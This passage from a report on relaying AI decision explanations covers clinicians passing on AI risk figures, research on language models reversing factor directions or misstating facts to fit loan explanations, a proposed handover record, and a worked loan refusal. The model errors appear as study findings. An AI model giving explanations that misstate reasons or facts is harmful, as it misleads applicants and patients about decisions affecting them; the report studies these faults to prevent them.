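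An employer that uses the same hiring tool in Vienna, Denver and Los Angeles could try to give each applicant only what local law requires. In Vienna and Los Angeles, it might not have to explain the tool's logic when a recruiter really made the decision, but it would have to be able to show that the recruiter did. In Denver, it would still have to describe the tool's role to applicants.

It would probably be simpler to record the tool's reasons and the recruiter's reasons for every rejection and offer both to all applicants. More of them might then dispute the result, which would be a burden on the employer, but the employer would have a record to check their complaints against.

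## Telling a patient what an AI system found

A doctor usually gives advice and leaves the decision to the patient, whereas Dana's bank has already decided by the time she hears from it. The patient may have to choose whether to have an operation based on a software prediction of something that might never happen.

The doctor also adds a judgement of her own. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome must stay with clinicians however accurate AI becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). If software recommends a vaginal birth but an obstetrician recommends a caesarean because the woman's last labour traumatised her, even a perfect account of the software's reasons would not explain the obstetrician's advice. The woman needs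 to know both what the software predicted and how the obstetrician judged it, and to be able to tell the two apart.

### When the software has already persuaded the doctor

A doctor who has absorbed an AI system's reasoning may pass it on as her own opinion. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI explanations affect doctors and the public. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

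The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. They gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in photographs of various skin conditions. Everyone judged 12 images with help from an AI system that was right about four times in five. Some people saw only its prediction, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model.

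When the AI was right, seeing its prediction with a written explanation raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When it was wrong, the prediction and explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the prediction alone. The explanations rarely invented features, but they often treated ambiguous ones as signs of disease. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A patient who hears such a reason from her doctor can't check it any better than these participants could, and the doctor's authority probably makes it more convincing.

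The doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training. That may be right, but the doctors' first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time without help, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did in the same task, which supports Xu's explanation.

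Doctors seemed less independent when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The researchers called participants deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Among doctors who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes this deference as particularly strong. However, the researchers spread 153 doctors over eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so the gap is roughly four people. A doctor who didn't recognise the disease would also count as deferential.

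Other studies have mixed results. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, cites a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions biased radiologists of all experience levels towards the wrong diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that adding explanations to AI predictions raised 76 dermatologists' average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. In the *Nature Medicine* study, primary care physicians gained 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with predictions alone, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

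If an AI system's explanation has swayed a doctor, her patient may mistake one opinion for two independent ones. Suppose the doctor reads in the explanation that a mole has an "irregular border", looks again and now sees one. She tells the patient, "The software flagged this as a possible melanoma, and I don't like the look of that border either." The patient takes this to mean that the software and the doctor reached the same conclusion separately. The patient would reasonably find that more alarming than the software's conclusion alone, and might agree to surgery because of it.

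The doctor can avoid this by writing down her own impression before she opens the AI's, as Xu and colleagues recommend. Their participants were about equally accurate overall in either order, so writing hers first may not produce better diagnoses. But it would let her say truthfully, "I thought this was harmless until I saw the software's result." Ankolekar points out that European explanation rights rest partly on the assumption that a human reviewer has made an independent assessment. A doctor with such a note can show that she made one.

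### Three ways to describe a 12% risk

Ruth, an invented patient aged 61, is deciding whether to take a daily tablet. A model estimates that she has a 12% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. The average for women her age is 8%. Her doctor could describe this result in several ways, all of them true:

| What the doctor says | What Ruth may think | What the doctor has left out |
|---|---|---|
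| "Your risk is 50% higher than average." | She is in serious danger, or even has a 50% chance of a heart attack. | Both of the risks |
| "That's four more heart attacks in every 100 women." | The difference is small. | The starting point, and that the total is 12 |
| "The computer flagged you as high risk." | Something is wrong with her heart. | Every number, and the cut-off that triggered the flag |

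The first statement comes from dividing 12 by 8, and the second from subtracting 8 from 12. Dividing makes the difference sound large even when the risk is tiny, since 12 in 10,000 is also 50% higher than 8 in 10,000. Subtracting leaves out Ruth's starting risk, since a rise from 1% to 5% is also four more in 100. Without saying anything false, a doctor could choose the first statement if they want Ruth to take the tablet, or the second if they think it unnecessary.

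Ruth learns least from the flag. If the software flags everyone above 10%, a woman at 11% and a woman at 60% get the same message. Cut-offs can confuse people even when they see the numbers. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2026) showed people a tool that recommends a mental health referral if a pregnant woman's risk of postpartum depression is above 30%. One patient assumed that treatment would start at 75% or 80% and asked about "those people in the middle". A health professional said that a nurse who saw a score of 32% might not know whom to call.

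Ji and Wang (2026), in *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, warn that patients may mistake a probability for a certainty, especially if nobody tells them the absolute risk, the baseline and the uncertainty. They call the resulting distress predictive anxiety. Extra appointments can add to it, because a woman suddenly asked to attend every week may conclude that her body is failing. Their evidence comes mostly from older kinds of prenatal screening, where false alarms made women more anxious in the short term even after doctors had ruled out a problem. They found almost no direct research on how AI predictions affect pregnant women.

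Ruth's doctor could keep both the uncertainty and the comparison by saying:

"Out of 100 women with records like yours, the model predicts that about 12 will have a heart attack in the next ten years and 88 won't. For women your age in general, it's about 8 in 100. We can't tell whether you'll be one of the 12, and the model's estimate could be off."

This wording uses the same 100 women and the same ten years for both risks, so Ruth can compare them directly. It also makes clear which women the average covers. If Ruth has diabetes and the average for women her age with diabetes is 11%, her result is ordinary for someone with her condition, and the doctor would mislead her by comparing her only with women in general.

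If she can, the doctor should replace the vague "could be off" with something more specific. For example, the developers may have tested the model mainly on men, or the hospital may have found that it overestimates risk in women over 60. Giving a figure such as 12.3% would imply more precision than the model has.

Ruth still can't decide about the tablet, because she doesn't know what it would do for her. Suppose it prevents a quarter of heart attacks. If 100 women like her took it for ten years, about 9 would have a heart attack instead of 12. The tablet would prevent a heart attack for three of them and make no difference to whether the other 97 had one. Some people would accept those odds, and others would rather not take a tablet every day.

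The doctor may also disagree with the number. She could say, "The model's estimate doesn't account for your mother's heart attack at 50, so I think your risk is somewhat higher than 12%. That part is my judgement." If she simply told Ruth "about 15%", Ruth would think the computer had calculated that figure.

### What clinicians told patients in mock consultations

The UK's Shared CAIRE project is unusual because its researchers recorded clinicians talking to actors playing patients, with an AI system's output in front of them. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports the results. The project recruited 13 actors and 21 clinicians, who had to advise on starting insulin or having a caesarean. The AI was a mock-up, and the researchers wrote its output in advance, sometimes making it contradict clinical guidance or oversimplify the patient's situation.

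In 41 of 53 consultations, the clinician did not tell the patient about the AI. That total seems to include some consultations where the clinician had no AI tool, so the true rate of not telling patients was probably a little lower. In one version, the actors saw the patient's supposed conversation with a chatbot, but none reported knowing that the consultation involved AI.

Some clinicians did not tell patients about the tool because it had not changed their advice, and others because they thought mentioning a computer would harm their relationship with the patient. One obstetrician had a patient whose scar from an earlier caesarean made a vaginal birth unsafe, but the tool recommended one. The obstetrician "definitely wasn't going to tell her" about the recommendation. Another obstetrician told her patient about the tool because it had produced a risk figure specific to that patient.

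If clinicians mostly mention AI when it supports them, patients will overestimate how often clinicians and AI agree. The project has only a few examples of clinicians mentioning AI in this selective way, and one diabetes doctor told a patient about a recommendation even though he did not entirely agree with it.

The tool also influenced what clinicians thought. One felt pressured to start a patient on insulin but would otherwise have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes. Another kept wondering what she had missed. Lawton and colleagues contrast this with an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, 54% of whom were confident they could ignore AI advice they disagreed with. Clinicians may find it harder to disagree with a tool when the patient is in the room.

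The clinicians generally preferred a version of the tool that showed information, such as the risk of a complication, without recommending anything. Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to use only this kind of tool until the law divides liability more fairly between clinicians and developers. Such a tool would also simplify the clinician's explanation, since any recommendation would be her own. But a high risk figure shown in red can push a doctor towards treatment almost as strongly as a written recommendation.

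### When the doctor and the software disagree

Clinicians have some reason to fear telling patients that they disagree with an AI system. Madanay's *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,606 US adults imagined having a scan for lung cancer. Some received a result from a radiologist alone. Others learned that the radiologist and an AI system agreed. The rest learned that one had measured a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and the other a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% risk. Whichever measured the smaller nodule recommended another scan in six months, and the other recommended more tests immediately.

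Participants then rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation on a six-point scale:

| What participants learned | Average agreement with the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Only the radiologist read the scan | 4.57 |
| The AI agreed with the radiologist | 4.55 |
| The radiologist recommended more testing than the AI | 4.63 |
| The radiologist recommended less testing than the AI | 4.01 |

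Only the last result differed significantly from the others. People in that group were also less likely to recommend the radiologist to family and friends. Their average agreement was still above the middle of the scale, so many of them accepted the advice. Hearing that the AI agreed did not make people more confident in the radiologist.

A radiologist who knows this could protect her reputation by ordering a test she considers unnecessary, or by not mentioning the AI's result. Patients who usually want as much treatment as possible were especially inclined to reject the advice to wait, and those who usually prefer less treatment objected when the radiologist wanted more tests than the AI did. A doctor might therefore ask what worries the patient before explaining the disagreement.

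Disagreement with an AI may also harm a doctor's image in other kinds of care. Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, summarises an experiment in which people in a stress-management session saw the doctor as lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed with him. A language model played the doctor, so this is weak evidence about how patients respond to a real one.

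### Whether to mention the AI at all

Lawton and colleagues think clinicians should decide case by case whether to tell patients that they used AI. Doctors already use many calculators and scoring systems without telling patients, and few people think this takes away a patient's freedom to choose. Talking about software could also distract patients from the reasons for the advice. Most of the actors in their study did not mind that the clinician had not mentioned the AI. One thought it was the doctor's choice, because the output "becomes their advice".

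Other actors wanted to know, particularly because birth and starting insulin are important events, and one wondered what else the clinician had left out. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, argue that clinicians have ethical and legal reasons to disclose AI's part in a treatment recommendation, though their survey suggests that disclosure also has a drawback.

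In a mid-2024 survey, 1,185 US adults each read six scenarios about decisions such as whether to have a lung biopsy. The advice came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a risk calculator or a doctor using AI. The odds of trusting the advice were 41% lower with AI than with a calculator, and 35% higher with a doctor alone than with a calculator. Willingness to follow the advice varied less. The odds of being willing were 16% lower with AI than with a calculator, and did not differ significantly between a calculator and a doctor alone.

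About half of the participants preferred a doctor with a calculator in every scenario except depression, where slightly more people chose a doctor alone. Only 18% to 21% preferred a doctor with AI. However, the researchers had told participants that calculators use simple arithmetic and can easily explain their results, whereas AI can't always explain its predictions, so the survey partly measured whether people like explanations. The decisions were also imaginary, so the survey can't show whether patients would turn down treatment after hearing that AI was involved.

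If a hospital called its AI model a "risk calculator", patients would expect simple arithmetic that someone could show them. The label would mislead them if the model works differently. A hospital might be tempted to use it because people trusted that label more.

Rossi and colleagues recommend telling patients what the AI adds, how well it works for people like them, and that the clinician remains in control. They didn't test whether doing so restores trust. The two sides partly agree, because Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to tell all patients that staff may use AI, and to list critical situations in which clinicians must always mention it.

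The comparison with ordinary tools is fair when software only retrieves a figure that the doctor could have looked up. It is much weaker when the AI changed the doctor's advice, or flagged something serious and the doctor disagreed. The doctor should tell the patient about the AI if knowing would give the patient good reason to act differently, which is the same test that separates tact from distortion. For example, a patient who learned that software had rated a nodule suspicious might reasonably ask for a second opinion. Where the law gives patients a right to ask for an explanation, they also can't use it if they don't know about the AI.

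The doctor can explain the disagreement as well as report it. She could say, "The software measured this at 9 millimetres and I measured 7, because it included part of a blood vessel. I'd wait six months, but we can ask a colleague to look." Some patients will still want an immediate scan that they don't need. Madanay and colleagues call for research into how radiologists should present such disagreements, and until someone does it, we don't know how much giving a good reason would help.

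### How much detail, and who has time to give it

Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software estimates an 87% chance that a nodule is cancer and highlights part of the scan. When the patient asks why, the radiologist realises she doesn't know. More technical detail might not help the patient, since research suggests that too much leads people to give up and defer to the doctor. Between 22% and 58% of people in the EU report difficulty understanding and using health information. Ankolekar would instead tell patients what the system recommends, how confident it is in practical terms, where it may be wrong and what other options they have.

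Benda and colleagues spoke to 18 patients, eight health professionals and a group of developers about a tool that predicts a woman's risk of postpartum depression. Most patients wanted to see everything that had affected the prediction, including things they couldn't change. Ideally, they also wanted to know how accurate the prediction was for them personally. One health professional suggested showing what lowered a woman's risk as well as what raised it. Labels copied from medical records, such as "thyroid preparations", would need rewording in plain language.

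These views are compatible, because a patient can want to know which facts about her the software used without wanting to know how the algorithm combined them. She may also want to know what would have changed the result. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which both physicians and people standing in for patients valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Their satisfaction doesn't show that they understood the explanations or that the explanations were true. Ruth's doctor shouldn't tell her that losing weight would bring her risk down to 9% just because the model's output falls when someone enters a lower weight.

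Patients differed on when they wanted the result. One wanted someone to sit down with her and go through the chart, while another wanted to see it online first because appointments leave little time to think. A US law on access to health records means some patients may see an AI prediction before anyone has discussed it with them. A clinic could ask each patient beforehand which she prefers, and put a plain explanation next to any score she might open alone. One patient was frightened that a high score might lead child protection services to take her child, so the explanation should also list who else will see the score.

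Everyone Benda and colleagues interviewed thought patients would need help with interpretation, and that a clinician was probably the best person to give it. Clinicians doubted they had the time. One asked how long she would have to spend explaining an alert after dealing with everything else it required. Some patients now also arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis, and Columbia DBMI notes that if it is wrong, the doctor has to talk them out of it and find the right one.

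An obstetrician in the Shared CAIRE project thought that software that showed the statistics on screen would speed up her clinic, because she wouldn't have to look them up. But another clinician disliked searching through a chatbot's conversation with the patient, and a third expected to have to ask everything again so that the patient would feel heard. A short list of figures with their sources would probably help more than a transcript.

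Several of these clinicians also asked where the tool's numbers came from. Without an answer, a doctor can't tell Ruth which patients the 8% average covers. Lawton and colleagues want developers to provide training on each tool's purpose, limits, cut-offs and training data, and hospitals to set aside time for it. General AI training would not be enough, because Ruth's doctor needs to know about this model.

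### Recordings of real consultations

None of these researchers compared an AI system's output with a recording of what a clinician then told a real patient. Benda and colleagues cite a review that found only ten studies of how providers and patients communicate about predictive models. Ji and Wang cite research on consultations supported by machine learning, in which clinicians and patients both struggled to turn scores into something personally meaningful. That suggests a problem, but it doesn't show how often a 12% risk reaches the patient as "50% higher" or as a flag.

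The Shared CAIRE researchers came closest to checking how accurately clinicians pass on an AI tool's figures, since they had both the tool's output and recordings of what the clinicians said. The published results don't show how accurate the clinicians were, though the researchers could still check the recordings. Outside clinicians who reviewed transcripts agreed with the outcome in 73% of cases, but a reviewer can agree that a woman should have a caesarean even if her doctor misquoted the risk.

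## What the AI system should produce for the relayer and the affected person

Many of the loan officers, intelligence officers and clinicians described so far had only a score, a coloured square or a flag, and supplied the reasons themselves. A handover record would give them the reasons, the data, the limits and who decided what. Before designing one, an organisation has to choose who receives which text, who writes it and what kind of reasons it contains.

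### One explanation or two

Dana and her loan officer need different things from the bank's explanation, although sending them the same text would let her check everything he told her against her own copy. The officer should know that the model never used income, so that he doesn't blame hers, while Dana would gain little from a long list of unused inputs.

Texts written separately for the relayer and the affected person may contradict each other. *Who Are You Explaining To?* describes XstrAI, a system that avoids this by producing every text from one fixed record. For each medical prediction, software stores the result, how much each factor raised or lowered the estimate, what each factor means, and claims that must not appear in any text, such as that a factor causes a disease. Language models then plan, write and review separate texts for the clinician, the patient and the data scientist,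 but they can't change the record. In one case, a draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for predicting a stroke, although both had lowered the estimate. The reviewing model flagged the error and sent the draft back.

Independent judges preferred XstrAI's texts for clinicians and patients to those from 11 simpler set-ups. They judged only the texts, so the study doesn't show what a clinician would tell a patient. Still, it seems better to produce two texts from the same record, one for the relayer and one for the affected person, provided the relayer can see both.

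### Directly or through a person

Software can send the explanation straight to the affected person, so the relayer can't change it. But if Dana only gets a letter, no one is there to notice that she has misunderstood it or to ask about the card she paid off.

In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues studied what people without technical training want to know about an AI system. They gave 43 people explanations of an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to score job-seekers' chances of finding work. Participants worked alone or in groups, starting with a few basic explanations, and could ask for more from a set of 36 that covered the data, how the system worked, its context and how staff would use it.

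They asked for context most often, including who was responsible and whether people could appeal. They also wanted to see how much each factor counted. One said, "That is the central point, the basis of the whole system." Another had supported the algorithm but turned against it after seeing that caring for relatives counted only for women.

Some participants found 36 explanations overwhelming, and groups made up mostly of job-seekers struggled most. One job-seeker said she was "too stupid" to solve a task. Another member of her group compared the texts to court letters, in which she understood every word but not the context. People who worked alone did better on the tasks than most groups but missed hearing other views.

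The participants were deciding whether the agency should use the algorithm, not reacting to a decision about themselves, so a refused applicant might ask different questions. The two groups chosen to represent job-seekers also had only eight members in total. Still, the study suggests that written explanations alone could fail the people with most at stake. The bank can send Dana the letter directly and have an officer go through it with her. The letter makes it harder for the officer to change the reasons, and he can answer questions it doesn't cover. None of these studies tested that combination.

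### Fixed wording, free text or a language model

A relayer who writes the explanation in free text can fit it to the case, but can also slant it. Using a list of fixed phrases prevents slanting, but the list may not include the real reason, as Massachusetts alleged of Earnest's menu. A language model can write fluently about any factor, but its reliability depends on the task.

The riskiest approach is to let the model work out the reasons. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had small open models assess real US mortgage applications and compared their reasons for refusal with the lenders'. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that the lender gave two reasons, the model gave three and only one matched. It also altered applications from minority neighbourhoods to make them appear to come from White ones. The models gave some reasons only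 for the unaltered versions, and the lenders mostly hadn't cited those reasons.

Models do better when they only have to put a list of attributions into words. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked whether five models gave the right direction for each factor (whether it helped or hurt the applicant), the right order of importance and the right recorded value:

| Model | Direction correct | Order correct | Value correct |
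|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

Even at the error rate of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lender that sent 100,000 letters with three factors each would get the direction of a factor's effect wrong about 4,200 times. Errors are concentrated where the data contradict common sense. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described this or two similar cases correctly, while the two best models did so 80% to 94% of the time. GPT-4o mini also misstated facts in ways that fit its explanations, such as telling employees who had outside job offers that they had received few.

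Strict instructions don't prevent this. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, gave a very small model the four leading factors in a credit decision and told it to stick to plain words and named factors. In the case they audited, it reversed the direction of three of the four. One case from such a small model is little evidence of how often this happens. But they also found that applicants' income raised their estimated risk almost as often as it lowered it, which helps explain why a model can't rely on common sense to judge a factor's direction.

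Checking each draft against the attributions works much better, as He and Martens found. Their further tests suggest how to write explanations that software can check. Words such as "slightly" and "minor" left the order of importance unclear, so the checking model reported errors in explanations that were arguably correct. Phrases such as "the second most important factor" avoided this. Having five models check each draft and vote improved the results for four of the five models that wrote the explanations.

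A bank can avoid most of these errors in letters by having ordinary software insert the recorded values into approved sentences. A language model is more useful for writing the officer's speaking notes, translating, and rewording technical terms, as long as every draft is checked.

### Principal reasons or counterfactuals

The letter could tell Dana what counted against her (the principal reasons) or what would have had to be different (a counterfactual). Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that principal reasons justify the decision to someone who deserves to know the main factors behind it, while counterfactuals help someone decide what to do next.

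Counterfactuals and principal reasons can each mislead when used alone. A counterfactual usually involves something easy to change, so it could hide that a decision rested largely on race. Shanklin and colleagues similarly warn that a lender could hide a protected characteristic behind an innocuous reason, which would defeat the anti-discrimination purpose of refusal notices. Principal reasons can be true but give the applicant no way to get approved. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) calls these "reasons without recourse" and proposes choosing factors by how likely the person is to get approved by changing them. That would help Dana plan, but the list might then leave out the main reason for her refusal.

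Barocas and his co-authors identify four assumptions that both kinds of explanation tend to rely on:

- **A change in the record matches something a person can do.** An applicant told to earn $5,000 more might move to a better-paid job. That would reset her length of employment, and the lender could refuse her again for that.
- **The lender's data show which changes are comparable.** One lender's data might treat a year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might treat it as equivalent to $10,000. The two could recommend different changes to the same applicant, and neither would know which she would find easier.
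- **Only this decision matters.** Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't turn it down to improve her chances of a loan.
- **The model is stable, consistent and gives a yes or no.** Lenders retrain their models. A model might also prefer applicants with two to four years in a job to those with five. And an applicant who follows the advice may qualify only at an interest rate she would never accept.

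The lender could give better advice if it knew more about the applicant's health, family and plans, but finding out would invade her privacy. It could also choose advice that serves its own interests, such as changes that lead to the most profitable interest rate. The three researchers recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to explain in the applicant's interest, and studying what refused applicants did before they were later approved. A bank could begin that study with its own records.

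*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows that a true reason can fail to help the person who acts on it. Under US public housing rules, assets above $100,000 disqualify a family, and so does owning a suitable home. One family in the test was disqualified on both grounds. Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. But if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

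A set of facts is a sufficient reason for refusal if it would have led to refusal whatever the other facts were. The paper shows that an explanation can lead to approval only if it names at least one changeable fact from every sufficient reason. The family has two sufficient reasons with nothing in common, its assets and its home, so it needs to hear about both. Dana has only one, her balances and her recent applications together, so changing either is enough.

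When a refusal had several independent reasons, explaining only one of them was almost never enough to lead to approval in six of the seven rule systems tested. Three of the systems covered US food assistance, student aid and public housing, and the others controlled access to software. For refusals with several reasons, the five leading commercial models gave explanations that could lead to approval 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons.

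Asking a model to name every rule that caused the refusal helped all the open models with room to improve. Asking three small models what the person should change did not help. Most of their answers proposed a definite change, but only about one in five answers would have led to approval. Giving those three models the complete list of reasons, computed from the rules, raised the share of explanations that could lead to approval to 95%. So an organisation should calculate which changes would work and use the model only to word the explanation.

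Some refused applicants can't qualify by changing anything within their control, and they should learn this before they spend months trying. In the three benefit systems, this was true of 45% to 86% of refusals with several reasons, because the applicant would have had to change something fixed, such as citizenship. These percentages count possible combinations of facts, not real applicants.

The record should have separate headings for the principal reasons for the decision and for counterfactuals, which are changes that would have led to a different decision. It should also state whether one change would have been enough or the person would have needed several.

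### Whether a simpler model would do

A bank could avoid some of these problems by using a scorecard that just adds up points. The officer could recalculate Dana's score by hand, and the bank wouldn't need a tool to estimate the reasons for it. The main argument against scorecards is that complex models predict better.

A more complex model's advantage can be small. Pratama and Tseng combined five models and tested the combined model on 6,517 loan applications, 1,422 of which ended in default. It missed six fewer defaults than a well-tuned random forest and reduced the estimated cost of errors by less than 2%. But a random forest, which averages many decision trees, is also hard to read. The result therefore shows only that a lender should measure what it gains from extra complexity, not that a scorecard would do as well.

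A simple model also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. The housing rules are public and simpler than most credit models, yet the family got a reason that wouldn't help them. An officer with a scorecard can also leave out any reason he finds awkward.

### The handover record

The record has nine fields, each meant to prevent a particular distortion. Some have been tested in part, mostly on language models, but the record as a whole has not:

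| Field | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Turning an estimate into a fact about the person | Argument |
| Reasons in order | Picking the least awkward reason, or inventing one | Tested: models given a fixed list mention nearly all of it |
| Data used and its source | Overlooking an old or wrong entry | Argument |
| What would change the result | Advice that leads to another refusal | Tested: models given every reason write more useful explanations |
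| Uncertainty | Dropping "possible" or "about" | Argument; telling models to keep hedges helped only partly |
| What the system cannot say | Presenting a correlation as a cause | Partly tested: XstrAI's records include such limits, among other features |
| The human's own reasons | Passing off a hunch as the model's result | Argument |
| Who decided | Blaming the computer, or claiming a review that never happened | Argument |
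| How to contest | Leaving the person with nobody to call | Argument; participants in Schmude and colleagues' study wanted to know about appeals |

Software should fill in and lock every field except the officer's own reasons. The officer should write those before the decision becomes final, because he could tailor later reasons to match the letter. He could still lie about whether an applicant's accent influenced him, but the lie would be in a record that an auditor can compare with his other cases.

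Nine fields may be too many to read during a call. The screen could show the reasons, what would change the result and whom to contact, with the rest one click away. But designers should be careful about what they hide. Schmude and colleagues put the exact weights on a second level, and one group couldn't work out a job-seeker's score because it was using the simplified version.

### Dana's record, letter and call

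Suppose the bank's system produces this record for Dana on 20 April:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Estimated chance of default 30%; the bank's limit is 25% |
| Reasons in order | 1. Card balances (14 points). 2. Recent applications to other lenders (6 points). Compared with an approved applicant at 10% |
| Data used and its source | Credit bureau report of 12 February: balances of $4,100, $3,300 and $1,800; four applications between November and January. Income not used |
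| What would change the result | Either change is enough. With no recent applications: 22%. With balances at the approved applicant's level: 14%. A new application could raise the estimate |
| Uncertainty | If the estimate is right, 7 in 10 such borrowers would repay. The bank has lent to few people above its limit, so it has little evidence about them |
| What the system cannot say | Why the balances rose, whether they would cause a default, or whether Dana herself would default |
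| The human's own reasons | None |
| Who decided | The bank, automatically. Its credit committee set the limit. Nobody assessed the case individually |
| How to contest | The lending review team can correct data and make exceptions. The officer can do neither |

Ordinary software could turn these entries into the main part of the letter, to which the bank would add the legal notices:

> We have refused your application for a $15,000 loan because our model estimated a 30% chance that you would default, and our limit is 25%. We made this decision automatically, and nobody has assessed your case individually. There were two main reasons. The more important was that your card balances were too high. Your credit report of 12 February showed $4,100, $3,300 and $1,800. The other was that you had made too many recent applications to other lenders. Your report showed four between November and January.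 Neither reason alone would have led us to refuse. If you make no new applications and nothing else changes, those four will stop counting after July, and our current model would estimate your risk at 22%. We can't promise to approve you then, because your records, our model or our limit may change. If any of these figures is wrong or out of date, or you want us to consider something they don't show, you can call our lending review team, who can correct the data and make an exception.

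Dana can now see the $3,300 balance on the card she cleared in March, which a total of $9,200 would have hidden. On the telephone, the officer could cover the same points in about two minutes:

> "Hello Dana, it's Sam from the bank. I'm sorry, but the bank has refused your loan application. I know you were hoping for better news. Can I take you through the reasons? Our model looked at your credit record and estimated a 30% chance that you would default. The bank's limit is 25%. It's only an estimate, and most people with that score would probably repay. Nobody here has looked at your case individually yet. There were two main reasons. The bigger one was your card balances, which your February report showed as $4,100, $3,300 and $1,800. Do those still sound right? The other was that you'd applied to other lenders four times between November and January. It took both to put you over the limit.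 If you don't apply anywhere else, the old applications stop counting after July, and that might be enough on its own. I can't promise, because the bank could change its rules by then. Paying down the cards would help too, but I wouldn't take out another loan to do it, because that would count as a new application. I can't make an exception myself, but the lending review team can. They can also correct anything that's out of date, and you can tell them about anything your record doesn't show, like a time when you couldn't work. I'll give you their number now, and all of this will be in your letter. What would you like to ask me?"

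The warning about another loan deals with one of the hidden assumptions. Someone told only to reduce her card balances might reasonably take out a loan to pay them off, and the loan application would then count against her in the model.

### When a manager asks for a different reason

Relayers will increasingly ask an AI assistant to write these messages, and some will ask it to change the reasons. Suppose a manager has to tell an employee that she won't get a bonus. The employee's record shows a rating of 2 out of 5 for customer relationships, mainly because she answers customers slowly.

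If the manager asks for a kinder message, the assistant should write one. It can begin with what the employee does well and suggest ways to reply faster, as long as she still learns that her rating was low, why it was low, and that she missed the bonus because of it.

If the manager asks for something vaguer, such as "your rating reflected a range of factors", the assistant should point out that the employee would not know what to improve or dispute. It could offer a shorter message that keeps the main reason.

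If a manager asks the assistant to blame the budget for a decision, the assistant should first ask whether the budget affected it. The manager may know something that isn't in the record, and if so, he should add it under his own reasons. If the budget played no part, the assistant should decline to write that it did and offer a kinder wording of the true reason.

An assistant that writes a false reason for a manager makes it quicker to produce and probably more convincing. That is a reason to refuse, even though the manager answers for the message and can write the false reason himself or use another assistant. The employer can catch false reasons written without the assistant by having software compare the final message with the record. The employer should probably not log every draft, because managers would then stop using the assistant to find kinder words.

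Developers' published guidance supports most of this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to meet the standards of a good professional, which include not deceiving third parties on behalf of those who instruct it. Claude may choose what to emphasise and phrase things compassionately, but it should not mislead people. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its models' behaviour and normally treats instructions as the clearest sign of that intent. But its values also include honesty and minimising harm, and a request to give an employee a false reason conflicts with both. These documents describe what the companies want their models to do, so an employer should test how its own assistant responds to such requests.

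### Objections

Loan applicants who know which factors counted may game the decision by improving their results without lowering their risk. Barocas and colleagues describe gaming as one case of a wider mismatch, where people change a factor in a way the lender didn't have in mind. The best remedy is to use factors that people can't easily improve without becoming safer borrowers. Secrecy makes more sense in computer security, where a full list of reasons could help an attacker, as Arunkumar V accepts. But a benefit claimant who is told only one of three reasons for a refusal may fix that problem, apply again and lose months of support.

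**Trade secrets.** Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist tools that let applicants try out unlimited changes, because an applicant might learn enough to reconstruct the model. Dana's letter describes one change in detail, so a competitor would need a great many such letters to do that, though applicants could pool theirs. The bank can reserve the full record for its staff and regulators.

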